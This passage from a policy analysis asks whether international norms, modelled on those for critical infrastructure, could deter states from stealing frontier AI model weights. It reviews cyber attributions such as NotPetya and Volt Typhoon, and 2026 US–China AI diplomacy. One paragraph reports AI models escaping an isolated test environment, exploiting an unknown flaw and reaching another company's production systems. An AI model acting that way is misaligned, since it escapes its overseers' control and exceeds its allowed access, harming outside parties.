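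The taboo on nuclear weapons shows how such a norm might develop. In the 1950s the US military treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment. Nye (2022) recounts in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* that President Eisenhower rejected advice to use them in Vietnam and near Taiwan, partly because he feared unintended consequences. Over time this prudence became a norm, which gave leaders another reason not to use them. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Nye thinks states accept norms because of coordination, prudence, damage to reputation and peer pressure. Prudence, at least, can restrain a state even when nobody can identify the culprit.

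Biological weapons are a closer comparison to weight theft than nuclear weapons are, because a state can develop them in secret but could not hide a nuclear strike. A treaty banned biological weapons in the 1970s but had weak provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union kept developing them. Nye argues that the ban still forces cheats to work in secret and risk widespread condemnation if evidence leaks. That would be of limited benefit against weight theft, since a thief would want to keep the theft secret with or without a norm.

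Other scholars argue more broadly that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement, and that it is better to manage breaches than to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute that enforcement therefore matters little. States may comply because they have promised little more than they would have done anyway. A promise never to steal a rival's weights would require much more of them, so good compliance with easier agreements is poor evidence that they would keep it.

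The record of public accusations also supports the sceptics. According to *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, a study of accusations in cyberspace, accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. This shows that an accusation alone rarely reforms a state that has already decided to attack, but not how many operations governments decided against for fear of being accused.

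A new UN text on weights would also take time to change what officials think is wrong. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, suggests that a norm's supporters can speed this up by appealing to a state's desire for a good reputation. Until then, the text would depend mostly on penalties and reputation, which usually require somebody to suspect the thief.

### How to tell restraint from fear of punishment

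If detected thefts fell after states adopted a norm, the norm might not be the cause. Thieves might have become better at hiding, or developers might have improved their security. Nye says that finding the cause in a particular case requires carefully reconstructing how officials reached a decision and what would have happened otherwise.

The best tests of whether a norm restrains governments would be thefts that a government wanted, expected to succeed and believed nobody could trace. A government that considered only gains and penalties would go ahead. If declassified files showed that officials rejected such a theft because their government had promised not to steal weights, fear of punishment could not explain the decision. The sceptics would have the better explanation if the officials had asked only whether the victim would find out and how it would respond.

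Developers could also keep their network records and search them again years later with better tools, which would reveal some thefts that the thieves had considered safe. If those thefts became rarer after the norm, while opportunities to steal stayed much the same, that would be evidence that states were holding back for reasons other than the risk of getting caught. Comparing states that accepted the norm with similar states that did not would strengthen the test. Even then, the states that accepted it might be those that had already decided to stop.

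## How states have treated the critical infrastructure norms since 2015

The UN General Assembly endorsed the 2015 norms on 23 December 2015, and on the same day hackers switched off part of Ukraine's power grid. The European Union and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. A Russian expert had helped write the norm against such attacks. Critics conclude from this and later attacks that the norms have failed. If so, there is little reason to copy them to prevent the theft of model weights. Defenders reply that the worst attacks are rare outside war and that governments increasingly use the norms to judge attacks.

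### The blackouts in Ukraine

The December 2015 attack hit a grid that served hundreds of thousands of customers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. A year later, hackers took down a transmission station north of Kyiv and left part of the city without power for an hour, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's (2023) study for EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. Both attacks deliberately cut off a public service in winter, which is very close to what norm 13(f) describes.

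Ukraine accused Russia within days of the first blackout, but other governments took years to act. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) imposed EU sanctions on Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, partly for the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. US prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers in October 2020, almost five years after the first blackout, but all six lived in Russia, where American police could not arrest them.

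### NotPetya

The same unit released the destructive program NotPetya on 27 June 2017. It hid the program in an update to M.E.Doc, one of only two tax programs that Ukraine had approved for companies working with the government. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but no key could restore the data it scrambled. It disrupted Ukrainian banks, airports and the metro, then spread through company networks to the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a port in Mumbai and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

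Two hospitals and dozens of medical offices in Pennsylvania lost critical computer systems for about a week, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

Failures to follow the protective norms made the damage from NotPetya worse. The malware spread partly through a software flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use until hackers obtained and leaked the agency's tools. Microsoft had released a patch more than three months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

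In February 2018, seven and a half months after the attack, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) blamed Russia, as did Ukraine, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania. Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued supporting statements. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the EU did so in 2020. Few of the accusers invoked any rules. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia and later the EU referred directly to international law, and that the EU cited the 2013 and 2015 GGE reports.

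The unit continued its operations. American prosecutors allege that in April 2018 it sent deceptive emails to organisations investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. In 2019 it allegedly defaced Georgian websites and tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network. These operations were much smaller than NotPetya, so public blame may have made the unit more careful. But NotPetya had also damaged Russian companies, which gave Russia its own reason to avoid another program that spread uncontrollably.

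### Viasat

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite network operated by the American company Viasat and used by Ukrainian public authorities, businesses and armed forces. The attack also interrupted remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and cut off nearly 9,000 internet subscribers in France, according to the UNIDIR report *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026).

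On 10 May 2022, the EU, Britain, the United States and other partners blamed Russia for a cyberattack on a satellite network serving Ukraine, less than eleven weeks after it happened. Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* describes this as the first time the EU attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state. The EU's 2020 sanctions had named a Russian military unit, but under EU rules that is not the same as holding the Russian government responsible.

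This time the accusers relied much more on the norms. The EU declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian government's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina*, called the attack contrary to "the expectations set by all UN Member States, including the Russian Federation". Norway referred to "agreed norms of state behaviour". The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs also accused Russia of violating the norms in its *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine*.

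The Viasat attack is a less clear breach of norm 13(f) than the blackouts. The laws of war allow attacks on military communications, and Ukraine's forces used the network, so Russia could argue that it had attacked a lawful target. Russia would find it harder to defend the disruption to German wind farms and French households.

The EU said it was considering further measures, but Russia already faced heavy sanctions for the invasion, and it is hard to identify any extra penalty for the satellite attack. In October 2022, Russian military hackers caused another blackout in Ukraine during a wave of missile strikes.

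### Volt Typhoon

A Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has been breaking into infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. Its targets include energy, water, transport and telecommunications organisations. Microsoft and the Five Eyes published their findings on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

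American agencies later became more certain. In *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also published, they judged "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment. They argued that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. Gaining secret access in peacetime so as to be able to cause damage later is called pre-positioning.

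The United States disrupted the network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used to hide its location. In October 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group had built another. The new network, which researchers call Silent Train, uses rapidly changing chains of hijacked devices. The group has used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

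The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Harm | Time to public attribution | Main accusers | Penalty or response | What the accused state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Power cuts, including one hour in part of Kyiv | Days for Ukraine; EU and US action in 2020 | Ukraine, EU, United States | EU sanctions and US charges | Released NotPetya |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | Seven and a half months | Five Eyes, Ukraine, three other European states | US and EU sanctions, US charges | Smaller operations, then Viasat |
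| Viasat, 2022 | Lost communications in Ukraine and several EU states | Less than eleven weeks | EU, Five Eyes, Norway | No identifiable extra penalty | Caused another blackout in Ukraine |
| Volt Typhoon, since 2021 | Secret access, no publicly known damage | About two years | Five Eyes | US disruption of its hidden network | Built a new network |

Penalties never came quickly enough to stop the next operation. Attribution became faster in the Russian cases, but partly because the Viasat attack came an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, which made the main suspect obvious.

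### Whether Volt Typhoon breached the norm

On a strict reading, Volt Typhoon's access does not breach norm 13(f), because it did not interrupt electricity or water supplies. The group also works with tools already on the victim's computers, a technique that Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* calls living off the land, so it may have changed very little on the systems it entered.

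On a broad reading, the access is the first stage of a damaging operation, so the norm should apply before the damage begins. If a foreign army secretly placed explosives under a bridge, few governments would accept that it had left the bridge alone just because traffic could still cross. The access might also be unlawful as a threat. In February 2025 the United States told the OEWG that China meant to deter American action by threatening to deprive civilians of essential services. A state that did this openly could violate the UN Charter's ban on threats of force, but it is less clear that a secret capability counts as a threat.

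Explosives have only one use, but access to a network can also serve espionage, which weakens the comparison. Microsoft lists espionage among the group's activities, and EuRepoC classifies the case partly as data theft. The American agencies can reasonably reply that a small water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort, but they are still inferring what China intends to do in a possible war.

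The strict reading fits the text better. Mraz reports that the status of pre-positioning under international law is unresolved, and the experts' 2021 explanation of the norm does not settle it either. But if the strict reading is right, a state could hold secret access to an entire country's infrastructure for years without violating the norm until it used that access. The norm would then do very little to restrict the most serious peacetime threat to infrastructure.

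Investigators who found a foreign agency inside a frontier AI developer's network would also have to judge whether it was there for theft or sabotage, but they would probably suspect theft first. The American agencies inferred that intruders in US utilities were preparing for sabotage partly because the utilities had so little worth stealing, whereas a frontier developer has a great deal.

On the strict reading, norm 13(f) would cover neither the access nor the copying. On the broad reading, the victim's government could complain about the access without knowing whether any weights had been copied, provided it could show that the intruder was preparing for sabotage. That would be hard to show, because the intruder might only have wanted to steal the laboratory's valuable files. A norm against secret access to frontier developers for any purpose would remove the need to show this, but it would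 also ban all cyber-espionage against them.

This kind of access could reach AI companies. *Silent Train* (2026), a report by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, which tracked the network, describes the group exploiting previously unknown flaws in platforms that administrators use to manage many machines at once. A single flaw in such a platform could expose a developer that runs its computers through it to both theft and sabotage.

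### The record up to late 2026

Mraz reports that nearly 40 per cent of state cyber operations in 2025 targeted critical sectors. The figure counts operations by target, whether or not they caused damage, so it does not by itself show widespread disregard for norm 13(f). The sectors include information technology, education and government, which were also the three most targeted in the Microsoft figures for 2023 and 2024 that Mraz reproduces. Many of these operations were probably ordinary spying on ministries and universities, which the norm does not forbid.

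Mraz also cites more than 420 million attacks on critical infrastructure in a year, a rise of 30 per cent. A total that large must consist mostly of automated attempts, many by criminals, so it is even weaker evidence of how states treat the norms.

EuRepoC's *Between Solidarity and Subsidiarity* (2026) found slightly fewer operations against EU targets in 2025, but each tended to affect more organisations. Individual operations often stayed below the EU's threshold for a "large-scale" incident, but together they imposed a serious burden. States that want to avoid a strong response have a reason to stay below such thresholds, whether or not they accept the norms.

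Destructive attempts still happen outside war zones. In late December 2025, attackers used data-wiping software against wind farms, solar farms and a heating plant in Poland. The power stayed on, and security researchers linked the attack to Russian state hackers. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted another China-backed operation that had targeted power companies and the Department of Energy, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

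### What public accusations achieve

Accusers often say they want to shame a state into behaving better. Finnemore and Hollis argue in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that shaming depends on a norm that already exists and that the accused state accepts. A government accused of torture usually denies the facts or offers another interpretation of them, because it can't openly defend torture. The rules for states online are less clear and less widely shared, so accusers have less to appeal to.

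By that standard, the norm against damaging infrastructure still has some force. Russia has denied responsibility for the attacks without claiming a right to cut power to another country's cities. In the February 2025 exchange at the UN, China's delegate responded to the American accusation by asking the United States to promise that it had never pre-positioned itself in anyone's infrastructure. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, which recounts the exchange, reports no defence of pre-positioning by either side. But China's delegate may have been implying that every state does it, which would hardly support the norm.

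Accusations can also help create a norm. Finnemore and Hollis describe an accusation as an "opening bid", in which the accuser proposes that nobody should do what the accused has done. Other states may accept the proposal, limit it or reject it. If enough of them make similar accusations over many years, the rule may become part of customary international law.

Some states already object to more than damage when they accuse others of cyber operations. The Government of Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) lists NotPetya alongside Russian intelligence's targeting of Canadian COVID-19 vaccine research. The EU went further in 2020, when the Council of the European Union sanctioned Unit 74455 for its attacks on the grid and, in the same decision, sanctioned two Chinese men and a Chinese company over the APT10 campaign, which had taken commercially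 sensitive data through service providers.

The EU relied on unauthorised access to sensitive data and "significant economic loss" when it acted against APT10, and did not need to show that the group had broken anything. Theft of model weights could meet the same test, so the EU could penalise it without waiting for a new UN norm. The EU would still have to identify the people or organisations involved, and the case would be harder to make if the thief used the weights only in secret and the developer lost no business.

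Finnemore and Hollis also count a condemnation that names no culprit as an accusation. Kristen Eichensehr, reviewing their article for the legal journal Jotwell, objects that an accusation normally has to accuse someone. Her objection to the word doesn't concern whether such condemnations are useful.

Eichensehr would require accusing states to publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations, because false or careless ones would distort any rule that grew out of them. The Volt Typhoon case supports this proposal. Zetter (2026) points out in *Silent Train* that officials called the intrusions highly sophisticated for years while giving few supporting details. A company's researchers described some of the methods in October 2026. A government that discovered stolen weights through an informant could not easily meet Eichensehr's standard.

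Accusations can also have unintended effects. After NotPetya, insurers refused to pay Merck and the food company Mondelēz, citing policy exclusions for "warlike action" by a government. A court ruled for Merck in 2021 and Mondelēz settled in 2022, but an AI developer might still hesitate to support a public accusation that gave its insurer an argument for refusing to pay.

### Whether the norms have restrained anyone

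Critics say the norms fail because states face so few consequences for breaking them. After each accusation, the accused state continued its operations, and after NotPetya the same military unit did so. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, writes that Western countries have a "punishment problem" because their leaders keep warning about attacks that then continue. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German research institute SWP, adds that governments have largely used up sanctions in wider political confrontations.

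Defenders point out that all three damaging cases in the table came from Russia's conflict with Ukraine, which began in 2014. No state has been publicly shown to have blacked out a major city in a country it was at peace with, although several probably could. Defenders also note that most accusing governments did not mention the norms after NotPetya, while many did after Viasat. According to RUSI, France and Czechia have cited violations of the norms when attributing attacks.

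Governments increasingly cite the norms when they accuse other states of attacks, but this mostly shows that accusers have adopted the norms' language. The accusers are largely European countries and their allies, which already supported the norms. It would be stronger evidence if countries outside that group began to condemn attacks by states they are friendly with.

The rarity of serious attacks is also weaker evidence that the norms work than it seems, because such attacks were rare before 2015 too. SecureWorld (2020) reported that John Demers, then the US assistant attorney general for national security, called the Ukrainian blackouts the first known destructive attacks on civilian critical infrastructure. That overlooks Shamoon, which wiped an oil company's computers in 2012, but cyberattacks were certainly not causing frequent blackouts before the norms were adopted.

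Defenders of the norms are right that nobody can observe an attack that a government decided against, but we can't infer from this why the government decided against it. In Volt Typhoon's case, the simplest explanation is that China has had no reason to use its access. If it wants the access for a war over Taiwan, cutting off American water supplies in peacetime would waste it.

If this explanation is right, restraint towards power grids is poor evidence that states would show similar restraint towards AI developers. An intruder in a power grid gains most by waiting for a war, but an intruder in an AI company does best to copy the model immediately, before the developer finds the intrusion or a newer model replaces it.

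### Data that could separate the explanations

The three explanations for restraint make different predictions, which are easier to test on infrastructure than on model weights because a successful disruption of infrastructure is usually visible.

| Main reason for restraint | Targets that intruders should spare | When their behaviour should change |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Protected services, even in countries too weak to retaliate | When states agree to protect something new |
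| Fear of retaliation | Valuable targets in countries able to hit back | When the victim becomes better at tracing or punishing attacks |
| Lack of motive | Most targets, protected or not | When a crisis or war begins |

To test these predictions, researchers would need to know how often state hackers could have disrupted a service and how often they did. Suppose that over several years, investigators found state hackers able to disrupt 200 networks that governments had publicly designated as critical and 200 similar networks without that designation. If the hackers disrupted 4 of the designated networks (2 per cent) and 12 of the others (6 per cent), the difference would suggest that designation mattered.

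Fear of retaliation could still explain that difference, since governments may defend designated networks more forcefully. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison only among countries with little ability to retaliate. If intruders still spared the designated networks there, fear would be a poor explanation. Intruders may also have had less reason to disrupt the designated networks, so researchers would need to compare networks whose disruption would have been equally useful to the intruders.

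The EuRepoC database scores incidents from 0 to 15 based on the type of attack, its physical effects and its social and political severity. Researchers could use such scores to measure whether attacks on protected services have become less severe. But public databases mainly contain operations that somebody discovered and disclosed, so researchers cannot use them to reliably count how often a state had access and chose not to use it.

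Security companies and intelligence agencies hold more of that information and could give totals to a trusted research body without naming victims. Meyer's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New "Global Mechanism" at the UN* describes a proposal by ICT4Peace, a non-governmental organisation, for states to review each other's compliance regularly, as they do on human rights in the UN Human Rights Council. Such reviews could collect these totals, along with information on how well states protect their own infrastructure. They would be less useful for discovering hidden access, because no state is likely to report its own.

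## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree to a norm

Any norm against stealing model weights would need the support of the United States and China, which make the world's most powerful models. Their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but none of the published outcomes mentions stealing weights. A general ban on theft looks unlikely for now, mainly because China would give up more than it would gain. Both governments would more easily accept a narrower agreement to keep stolen models away from criminals and to avoid a crisis over a false accusation.

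### What the 2026 summits produced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Some websites reported that the two had signed an AI safety pact during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and others denied it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, large farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI, which supports the denials.

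The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, alongside trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. On the Chinese side, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, covers AI in a single sentence with no detail.

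Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of outcomes. The seventh item establishes a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange scheduled for November, and provides for a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, which is almost the same but uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology and sets the next exchange for "by" November. Neither passage mentions theft or distillation.

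In July, Bessent had already said that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, and that Washington did not condone the theft of intellectual property (Asia Times, 2026). George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that more sensitive subjects, including distillation, could come up at later meetings.

In a 10 November speech on the planned dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents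 they would report, or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". It describes no new mechanism. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement.

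These accounts also do not report a separate session of the AI Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation. Theft of weights is not publicly on the agenda. Bessent said the presidents did not even discuss the espionage allegations then surrounding a former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

### What the United States would gain and give up

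The United States is home to most of the leading closed models, so it has the most to lose from theft. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A ban on stealing weights would help protect that lead without slowing American developers.

In return, American intelligence agencies would have to refrain from stealing the weights of Chinese models. This may be a smaller concession than it seems, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, for example, announced its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release the full weights within two weeks. The concession would matter mainly for unpublished models, especially any that the Chinese military uses.

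Trump has also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection is less relevant to a ban on theft, which would restrict spies rather than developers. It would matter more if the ban included foreign inspections or an international security standard for American laboratories.

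### What China would gain and give up

China's best models are slightly behind the American ones, so it has more to gain than the United States from stealing weights and less to lose if others steal its own. A promise not to steal weights should be easy to reconcile with Beijing's official position, since it denies accusations of such theft anyway and Xi made a similar promise about commercial secrets in 2015. But China might still object because of what it thinks the promise is meant to achieve.

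Chinese commentators already suspect that Washington uses AI diplomacy to preserve its lead. A July commentary in Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, argued that the United States no longer expects to defeat China outright and is trying to prolong its advantage, according to Asia Times. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen thought that China cared more about access to technology and relief from export controls, but that Washington would not compromise on these and wanted global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind.

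A norm that protected closed American models while American export controls stayed in place would fit that description rather well. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres.

China has something to gain from limits on theft because it has unpublished models and military systems to protect. American negotiators could also cite China's 2021 UN proposal against stealing "important data". But that proposal covered only critical infrastructure, and a government can support a broad principle about data while objecting to a rule about the particular data it wants.

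China is also worried about American models that are good at hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos changed the discussion in Beijing. Officials there first suspected hype, then feared that American companies would develop such models and keep them from China while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

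The same fear could also push China away from a norm, because a government that cannot buy a model able to find the flaws in its own networks has a defensive reason to steal it. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. If American developers checked Chinese infrastructure for flaws, or let Chinese defenders use a model under supervision, China would have less reason to steal the weights. The idea would meet strong opposition in Washington, because it would help harden networks that American agencies want to enter.

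### Why a general ban would need something in exchange

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let A be what China would gain by stealing American weights, and B what the United States would gain by stealing Chinese ones. If the two countries are purely rivals, each gain is an equal loss to the other. Let H be the value that each of them places on avoiding the dangers that theft creates for both, such as a stolen model leaking to terrorists. If both governments kept a promise not to steal, the change for each would be:

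United States: A − B + H

China: B − A + H

Both countries benefit from the ban only if H is larger than the difference between A and B. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and H is 2, in arbitrary units. The United States then gains 8 and China loses 4. China should refuse unless it gets something else worth more than 4, such as easier access to chips. The United States could give up as much as 8 without ending up worse off.

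The numbers are invented, but the structure shows why a ban on theft is harder to agree on than a promise about crisis communication. It also shows what could change China's mind. If Chinese developers caught up and kept their best models private, B would rise towards A, and even a small shared danger would be enough to persuade China. If a stolen model caused a serious attack in both countries, H would rise.

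All of this assumes that both sides keep the promise, and neither has a reason to agree if it expects the other to continue stealing.

### Russia and the middle powers

Russia has no frontier AI developer, so a ban on stealing model weights would protect little of its own and rule out one way of catching up. It has also argued for years that voluntary norms are ineffective and that states need binding rules. A treaty would take longer to negotiate and be harder to reconcile with secret intelligence work, so Western diplomats have some reason to suspect that Russia demands one to avoid voluntary commitments. But Russia could fairly answer that the countries that most favor voluntary norms have not shown that such norms restrain anyone.

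China, Russia and the United States have recently shown little willingness to accept outside supervision. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. None concerns AI or cyber operations. In the third point, the leaders stress state consent and warn the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" against abusing their jurisdiction, which does not suggest that their governments would let an international panel decide who had stolen a model. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

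Most other countries depend on models they do not control. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access to them without warning.

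A middle power could therefore ask why it should help protect models that Washington can withdraw within days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep openly published models as a hedge. Middle powers could reasonably ask for these guarantees in return for supporting a norm on weights, and the guarantees would also make a country that has been cut off less tempted to buy a stolen copy.

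Middle powers still have a reason to want such a norm, since criminals could use a stolen model against them too. Their participation matters because an agreement between only the United States and China would not commit middle powers to investigate a theft or refuse a stolen copy. China may win their support more easily than the United States could, since it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

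### A narrower agreement that could come first

The United States and China could leave theft by governments aside and start with dangers that both want to avoid, such as criminals or terrorists obtaining a powerful model. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) name AI-assisted terrorism as a threat to both countries, although Sarah Kreps of Cornell University warns that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

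The other shared danger is a crisis over a mistaken accusation, which AI agents have made more realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. If they had instead reached a Chinese AI laboratory and copied some files, the Chinese government might well have blamed the US government, which would have needed a fast and credible way to explain that a test had gone wrong.

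A first agreement could contain three promises. Neither government would pass stolen weights to anyone outside the state, and each would act against criminals on its territory who held them. Each would warn the other if a dangerous model reached a criminal group. Each would also ask about a suspicious intrusion through the incident channel before responding to it as an attack.

These promises largely remove A and B from the calculation, because a state that wants a rival's model for its own use would give up little by making them. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a similar case for the incident channel. Sun told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities", without first establishing strategic trust, and that agreed contacts and categories of incident would help both sides clarify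 facts and intentions early in a crisis.

There is some precedent for police cooperation between the United States and China. According to the official Chinese list from September, their agencies solved several drug cases together and caught dozens of suspects. Cooperating on the theft of weights would be harder, because some Chinese hackers work for the state as well as for themselves, and Beijing would be very unlikely to hand over the records of a contractor that its intelligence service employs.

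Open publication is another obstacle, because other states can't easily ask China to keep dangerous models from criminals while its companies publish models that criminals can download. British and American testers found in July that the safeguards on one such model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It was still much weaker than the best closed models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in a browser's software, the most severe outcome was taking control of what code the program runs. The most capable closed models did this in about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 did it in none. A stolen closed model would therefore have helped criminals far more that summer than a published one did. The promises should cover models that are clearly more dangerous than anything already published, and the negotiators would have to revise that threshold often.

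States could also find it awkward to keep the promise to warn. If China had secretly stolen an American model and a criminal group then stole China's copy, China could not give a full warning without admitting its own theft. The agreement would work better if it let governments report that a dangerous model had been stolen without saying how they knew.

American officials would probably have doubts about the third promise, because asking China about an intrusion could alert the thief, who might then move the files. They could limit the promise to incidents where delay might lead to retaliation, such as an apparent attack by AI agents on a military network or a power grid. Investigators could still pursue ordinary thefts quietly.

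It is also uncertain whether anyone would answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up the new channel but questions whether they will use it effectively. He also notes that companies have no part in it, which is a serious gap because the first people to notice a theft or a runaway agent will probably work for a developer.

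### Where states could negotiate

The incident channel belongs to the two governments, and any wider norm would need another forum. The table compares the three most obvious ones.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it offers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI Dialogue | Two governments | A planned incident channel and access to both presidents | Leaves out every other possible thief, host and buyer |
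| Global Mechanism | All UN members | The eleven existing norms and a mandate to discuss new ones | Any state can block a decision |
| Manchester Compact | The G20 | A British plan for principles on AI in 2027 | American opposition to global AI rules |

The bilateral talks are the best place to begin, because they can stay confidential and include the two governments whose restraint matters most. But they are fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington among the strains on the relationship. A channel that depends on two presidents' goodwill could close when either leaves office. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing is more hopeful, and interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as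 an effort to make the stability "more durable and institutionalized".

The UN's Global Mechanism will outlast any president, and a norm adopted there would apply to the countries through which stolen weights might pass. But it makes decisions by consensus, and a proposal on weights would immediately become part of the old dispute over whether to write new norms at all. Governments could more easily use it to explain how the existing norms on requests for help apply to a stolen model, because that wouldn't require a new one.

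The newest plan is Britain's "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would seek during the country's 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include theft of weights, but a promise to disclose incidents could easily cover the theft of a dangerous model. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and many of the middle powers, and a group of 20 can agree on a text faster than the whole UN can.

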